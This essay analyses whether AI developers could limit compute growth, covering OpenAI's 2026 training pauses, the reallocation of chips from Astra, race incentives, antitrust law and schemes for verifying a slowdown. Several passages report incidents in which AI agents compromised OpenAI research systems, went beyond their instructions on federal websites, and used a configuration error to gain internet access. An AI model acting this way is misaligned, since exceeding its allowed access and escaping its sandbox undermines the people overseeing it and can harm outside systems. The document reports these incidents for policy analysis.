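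The assumption most open to challenge is that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without needing more chips. It also tests a version that includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduced the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

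AI agents could change that result considerably. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. An hour of an agent's work is probably worth less than an hour of a researcher's, so these figures overstate the growth of research labour. If useful research labour grew tenfold a year while compute tripled, halving the growth of compute would cut the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter in the version of the model that includes researchers. In that case, a limit on compute would still slow AI progress, but much less than in the simpler model.

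OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that could become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. Researchers who can write code almost instantly may spend their time waiting for experiments to run. In the version with researchers, labour and compute can substitute for each other without limit, so it cannot represent a point where more agents stop helping. If such a point exists, limits on R&D compute would slow progress more as agents improve. Outsiders will need more evidence from inside the companies to know which effect is stronger.

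### Two pauses in the summer of 2026

On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised some of its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that gives models isolated spaces to run code during training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in frontier training at OpenAI, with resources moving towards safety. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

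The July shutdown reduced training compute. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to run under the new restrictions. The shutdown affected many projects at once because they all relied on the same service, and researchers could not simply switch to another model.

The August restriction was narrower because it applied only to Astra. After the 7 August finding about the model's hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed work on it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, most of the chips Astra lost went to other models.

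The company did not publish the underlying numbers of chips, but its percentages are enough to work out their proportions. Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their allocation, other models gained 17.2%, and the gain offset about 85% of the loss. Let a be the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and b the allocation to all others. Then:

0.172b = 0.85 × 0.592a

So b is about 2.9 times a, which means Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. The part of the fall that was not compensated for is 15% of 0.592a, or about 2% of the total. In the table, the total before the restriction is 100.

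| Calculated from OpenAI's percentages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The Next Web concluded that "the compute moved rather than stopped", and said the data measured what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. The first point is right, but the second is a little unfair, because OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, not to reduce its total use of compute. Moving the chips to other models did not defeat that purpose, though it would have defeated a limit on the growth of training compute.

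The reallocation is easy to explain if OpenAI has too few chips for all the projects that need them. The American Bazaar, relaying a Financial Times report from early 2026, wrote that OpenAI's researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and that those working on anything other than language models increasingly received none or too few to test their ideas. With such a shortage, restricting one project would free chips for others. OpenAI heard from researchers who had found other uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra.

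Some of those other uses may have been safety research. Altman told TIME that the slowdown had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. The August figures sort chips by model, not purpose, so the 17.2% rise could include both safety experiments on older models and work to make those models more capable.

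The fall in Astra's allocation is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class reinforcement learning, measured by chips, was run to test the new safety and security measures. The 59.2% drop started from this unusual level, and part of it may have been the end of those tests. OpenAI probably lost less ordinary training on Astra that week than the percentage suggests.

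These figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. They leave out pre-training and serving, so the missing 2% may have gone to either. Under a longer restriction, researchers might run out of worthwhile uses for the freed chips, or they might adapt their projects and use even more of them.

Another of OpenAI's measurements is consistent with research continuing despite the restrictions. In August 2026, when the largest training run was on hold, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The count does not reflect the size of the experiments, and OpenAI had more compute and better coding agents than a year earlier, which may explain some of the increase.

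The restrictions did slow some work. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many projects were still waiting to move to the secure environments. A company can lose time on its most advanced model even when its chips are as busy as before. For a policy meant to delay dangerous capabilities, the lost time may matter more than total compute, as long as the other models do not reach the same capabilities.

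A limit like the one OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have to cover all of the company's R&D compute to prevent this sort of shift between models. OpenAI could still use the chips to run models for customers, which the 2023 wording allowed and for which it is short of capacity. Training compute would then grow more slowly while the data centres stayed full. But OpenAI could give the chips to its researchers as soon as the limit ended.

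In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, further delaying the run it had held back in August. Condon (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

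On 23 October, about four weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming frontier training. The company had cut off internet access during frontier training, then restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The largest run planned in the summer has therefore probably gone ahead or been replaced by a newer plan, although a general restart does not show that OpenAI started that particular run. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model.

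## Whether leading developers could limit compute growth together

When OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join in. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In 2023, OpenAI had called for an agreement among "the most advanced efforts" to limit compute growth together. Each developer would need a reason to keep such an agreement, and outsiders would need a way to check that developers were keeping it.

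### The incentive to race

The table shows the problem for two companies, A and B, with illustrative payoffs. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B limits its compute | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its compute | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint limit, worth 3 points to each, to a race, worth 1 point to each. But each company gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI developers in July 2026.

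A penalty for cheating can change the outcome. Suppose a company that cheats is caught with probability q and loses F if caught. Racing while the other company holds back is then worth 4 − qF, which is less than 3 if qF is greater than 1. If monitors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than 2, the full amount a company gains from a joint limit compared with a race. Better monitoring would allow a smaller penalty, but someone would still need the power to impose it, and companies don't have that power over their rivals.

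The 4 in the table is open to dispute. If a dangerous AI would harm its own developer along with everyone else, racing alone might be worth only 2. In that case, A does better by holding back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The companies would then need good evidence about each other's conduct, but no penalty. The kind of agreement that could work therefore depends partly on how dangerous the leaders think AI is.

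In July, leading developers disagreed about whether they could limit compute growth together. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised by how much talk of doom he heard. His own chief scientist, however, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

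More AI leaders backed a slowdown in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, pointed out that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were an attempt at regulatory capture.

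Daring a company to slow down alone is not a fair test of its sincerity, because it can want a joint limit and still race without one. But OpenAI had just slowed work on one model for a few weeks and remained a leading developer, so a short slowdown seems to set a developer back much less than the 0 in the table implies, though a long one could be different.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside each company could report whether that company was keeping to a compute limit.

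China makes a joint slowdown harder. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those of authoritarian countries. With a six-month lead, they could slow down by at most six months in total, unless China agreed to slow down too. He thought the most feasible agreement with such governments was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest to agree on, although he argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

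### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to produce less usually risk breaking antitrust law, because their customers may pay more or get worse products. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models could look similar in court, even if its purpose is safety. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

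Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, Scripps News reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement that could harm paying subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether such cooperation needs special protection.

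Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as giving evaluators access. A private agreement to limit compute growth, like the one OpenAI described in February 2023, carries much more legal risk. The risk would be lower if governments set the limit, as they could under the international authority OpenAI proposed that May.

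### What a limit could count

Compute is a natural target for limits because frontier AI needs so much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and argues that outsiders can detect development on this scale. But a limit could apply to any of several measures of compute, and each would leave different gaps.

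| What the limit counts | What outsiders could verify | What it would miss | Where spare compute could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | The size of declared runs, from chip records | Many experiments; better methods | Experiments, other models or serving |
| Total research compute | The split between research and serving, but only with monitoring inside data centres | Research disguised as serving; methods that need little compute | Serving, then back to research when the limit ends |
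| Chips a developer controls | Sales records, deliveries and inspections | Hidden chips; better software | Other developers, unless the limit covers them too |
| Electrical power | Grid connections, permits and satellite images | More efficient chips | Other countries, or many small sites |

#### Training runs

The most detailed proposal of this kind is in the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which calls for hard caps on the compute used both to train AI and to run it. His example caps training at 10²⁷ operations per model and requires developers to register any run above 10²⁵.

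Running at 30% of their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take almost thirteen months to reach the cap. All the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could reach it in about three weeks. A fixed cap of this size would therefore soon constrain a company that might have been able to keep expanding under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which limited only the rate of growth.

Aguirre counts all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to generate training data with other models and to train any larger model whose abilities developers copied into it. A developer therefore could not escape the cap by splitting a run into stages. But trial models that people examine and reject do not count. Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so this exemption could leave a large part of its research unrestricted. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers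 quickly found other uses for chips taken off Astra, and a cap on individual runs would encourage developers to redirect chips in the same way.

Aguirre's cap on running AI would directly restrict a different danger, the burst of automated research that critics of the build-out fear. It would limit a single system to 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. He counts all the computation that feeds into an output, so many copies working together on one research project would probably count as one system. If each copy of the first AGI needed 10,000 chips, only ten could legally work together, however many chips the world had. Companies could still run separate copies for separate customers.

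Aguirre would enforce the caps by building controls into the chips. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. Software updates could add some of the controls to existing chips, but reliable controls would require new chip designs. The authority could lower the caps as better methods made each operation more productive.

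#### Total research compute

A limit on all R&D compute is the closest to the 2023 wording but the hardest of these limits to verify, because developers can switch the same chips between research and serving users.

One idea is to restrict how fast racks of chips can exchange data. Ordinary training requires them to exchange very large updates, whereas serving a model mostly involves sending text. At 10 megabytes a second, an update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day to send, assuming one byte per parameter. But some training methods exchange updates only occasionally, so the restriction would slow secret training without ruling it out. Inspectors could also record a random sample of what enters and leaves the racks, then rerun it to check that the declared program produced the declared output. This might require access to trade secrets or customers' messages.

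Even under a perfectly enforced limit, developers could still test ideas that need little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute that went into developing each of 36 pre-training improvements used by Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He doubts that compute caps alone would slow such progress much. But among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that trend continued, a fixed cap would block more of these ideas over time. That would be closer to the assumption in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that progress in methods depends on experimental compute.

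#### Chips and power

Chips are relatively easy to count, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. A limit would have to apply to the chips a developer uses rather than those it owns, because OpenAI's cloud partners own virtually all of its capacity. It would also need to cover total computing power, not just the number of chips, or developers could expand by using faster ones.

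Outsiders can estimate how much power a data center uses, but power is a poor measure of computing. OpenAI's plan for 2030 implies about three times as much computing per gigawatt as in 2025, and a limit set in gigawatts would not account for that gain. Outside estimates can also be wrong about what is running, as Epoch AI's were at Abilene in April 2026. Power works better as a check on the chip numbers developers declare than as the limit itself.

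A worldwide limit on chips or power would slow the growth of N, the number of AGI copies that existing hardware could run, but it would also restrict the compute that OpenAI needs to serve customers and earn enough to pay its compute rent. The limit that best fits OpenAI's proposal is hard to verify, and limits that are easier to verify would cost OpenAI more.

### The "verified slowdown"

In July 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported. In their scenario, AI Futures expects superintelligence around 2030 without a deal, and the agreement delays it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other:

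1. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, with auditors in the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by locating large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, at the same rate.

The plan counts chips, but it limits AI capability rather than the number of chips. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, then run millions or even billions of copies of it, partly to work on alignment. This would take an enormous number of chips, and safety would depend on keeping the copies inside monitored data centres. If the agreement collapsed during the pause, whoever controlled those data centres would have far more hardware for a rapid takeoff than anyone has now. The plan's designers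 want to finish the work within about a decade because they expect agreements like this to break down eventually.

*AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would be equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, more than three quarters of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. No single country would be hiding all of the missing chips, and the project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on how quickly methods improve. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected to treating restrictions on giant data centres as sufficient, while another thought a breakthrough at a small laboratory was unlikely, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale.

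Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Friedman is more sceptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. He also argues that each country would still have to trust inspectors, monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips. Inspection can reduce the trust required, but if the tools are late, governments may have to decide before they can verify anything.

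Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he partly regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would make a deal more likely by adopting serious rules first, because it would already be applying a version of what it was asking China to accept.

### OpenAI's share of the total

OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share was 12.5% and it had held its capacity constant for a year while everyone else tripled theirs, the world total would have been about 8% smaller at the end of that year, even if nobody had taken the chips OpenAI gave up. At that growth rate, the rest of the industry would make up the 8% in about a month. If other companies had taken three quarters of the chips, the delay would have been about a week.

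OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, much less than the capital spending planned by each of four larger companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or roughly $740 billion together. These figures overlap with OpenAI's budget because Microsoft and Amazon build some of the data centres OpenAI rents, and they include spending on things other than AI. Chinese companies spend less, but an American agreement would not cover them. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised about $53 billion over three years.

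Other companies can also replace OpenAI as a customer, as Microsoft did when it took over the site next to Abilene.

The opposing argument is that OpenAI's orders helped create the supply. Long commitments like the Oracle contract and the Ohio lease help builders borrow money, and OpenAI's orders from AMD and Broadcom encourage chip makers to expand. ChatGPT's success also gave rivals a reason to spend more, although nobody can say how much they would have spent anyway.

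Both arguments are plausible, but over different periods. For a year or two, factories can make only so many chips, and in a shortage other buyers take whatever OpenAI doesn't. Over five years, manufacturers and builders respond to orders, so restraint by OpenAI from 2023 could have made a larger difference by 2030 than the calculation for one year suggests. OpenAI would still have needed others to join in. Even the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of all operating compute at the end of 2025, so an agreement among them alone would leave plenty of capacity for an outsider to rent.

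### Long contracts and very large sites

Contracts for future capacity make later restraint more expensive. If a third of the $856 billion in OpenAI's July 2026 plan were for R&D, a strict limit on training could force the company to find other uses for about $285 billion worth of computing. It could serve more customers, but only if they would pay enough for the extra service to cover the rent. A limit that allowed slower growth would leave less spare capacity.

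A limit would also cost others besides OpenAI. Builders have borrowed against OpenAI's rent, and Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, has a direct interest in OpenAI's ability to pay because of its guarantee in Ohio. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so politicians who imposed a limit might have to defend a fall in many voters' savings. This gives more people a reason to oppose a limit, though it doesn't make one impossible.

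Construction of the Ohio campus continues until 2032, so a limit agreed in 2026 could still change how much of it SB Energy builds. After the buildings are finished, a limit could change only how OpenAI uses them or who uses them instead.

Very large sites make some of the inspectors' work easier, because nobody can hide an 8 GW campus and a few such sites are simpler to monitor than thousands of small ones. Altman made a similar point in his 2023 footnote. But inspectors would still need access inside to tell whether the computers are training models or serving them to users, and a site that large could also accommodate a sudden expansion of research.

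The build-out makes a limit easier to verify in the next few years, but that advantage may not last. Chips and methods keep improving, and Alexander warns that once developers can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no country could rely on inspections. The build-out's contracts also make a limit harder to accept.

### What governments require

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, with Greg Brockman attending for OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force,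 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The accord does not limit compute growth. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could in principle count chips or check the size of training runs, but they would have no agreed limit to compare the figures with.

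An executive order in June set up voluntary testing and early government access for frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Over the summer, the government also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use finished models, but developers remained free to train new ones and add data centres.

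Some laws refer to training compute, but as a trigger for other duties. The European Union places extra requirements on the most capable general-purpose models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. A developer that crosses such a threshold has more obligations but can keep increasing its compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses this use of thresholds and its limitations.

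Transformer thought the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was the best so far in Congress, but it seemed unlikely to advance far. The proposed antitrust exemption would let companies agree on a slowdown but would not require one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and he has also called for a moratorium on new data centres. Of these proposals, a national moratorium would limit the supply of compute most directly, although developers could still build abroad.

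The local opponents behind Lordstown's ban and the measures voters approved in November may slow construction sooner than any of these. They worried mostly about resources such as electricity, water and land, and their rules apply equally to data centres that train new models and those that only serve customers.
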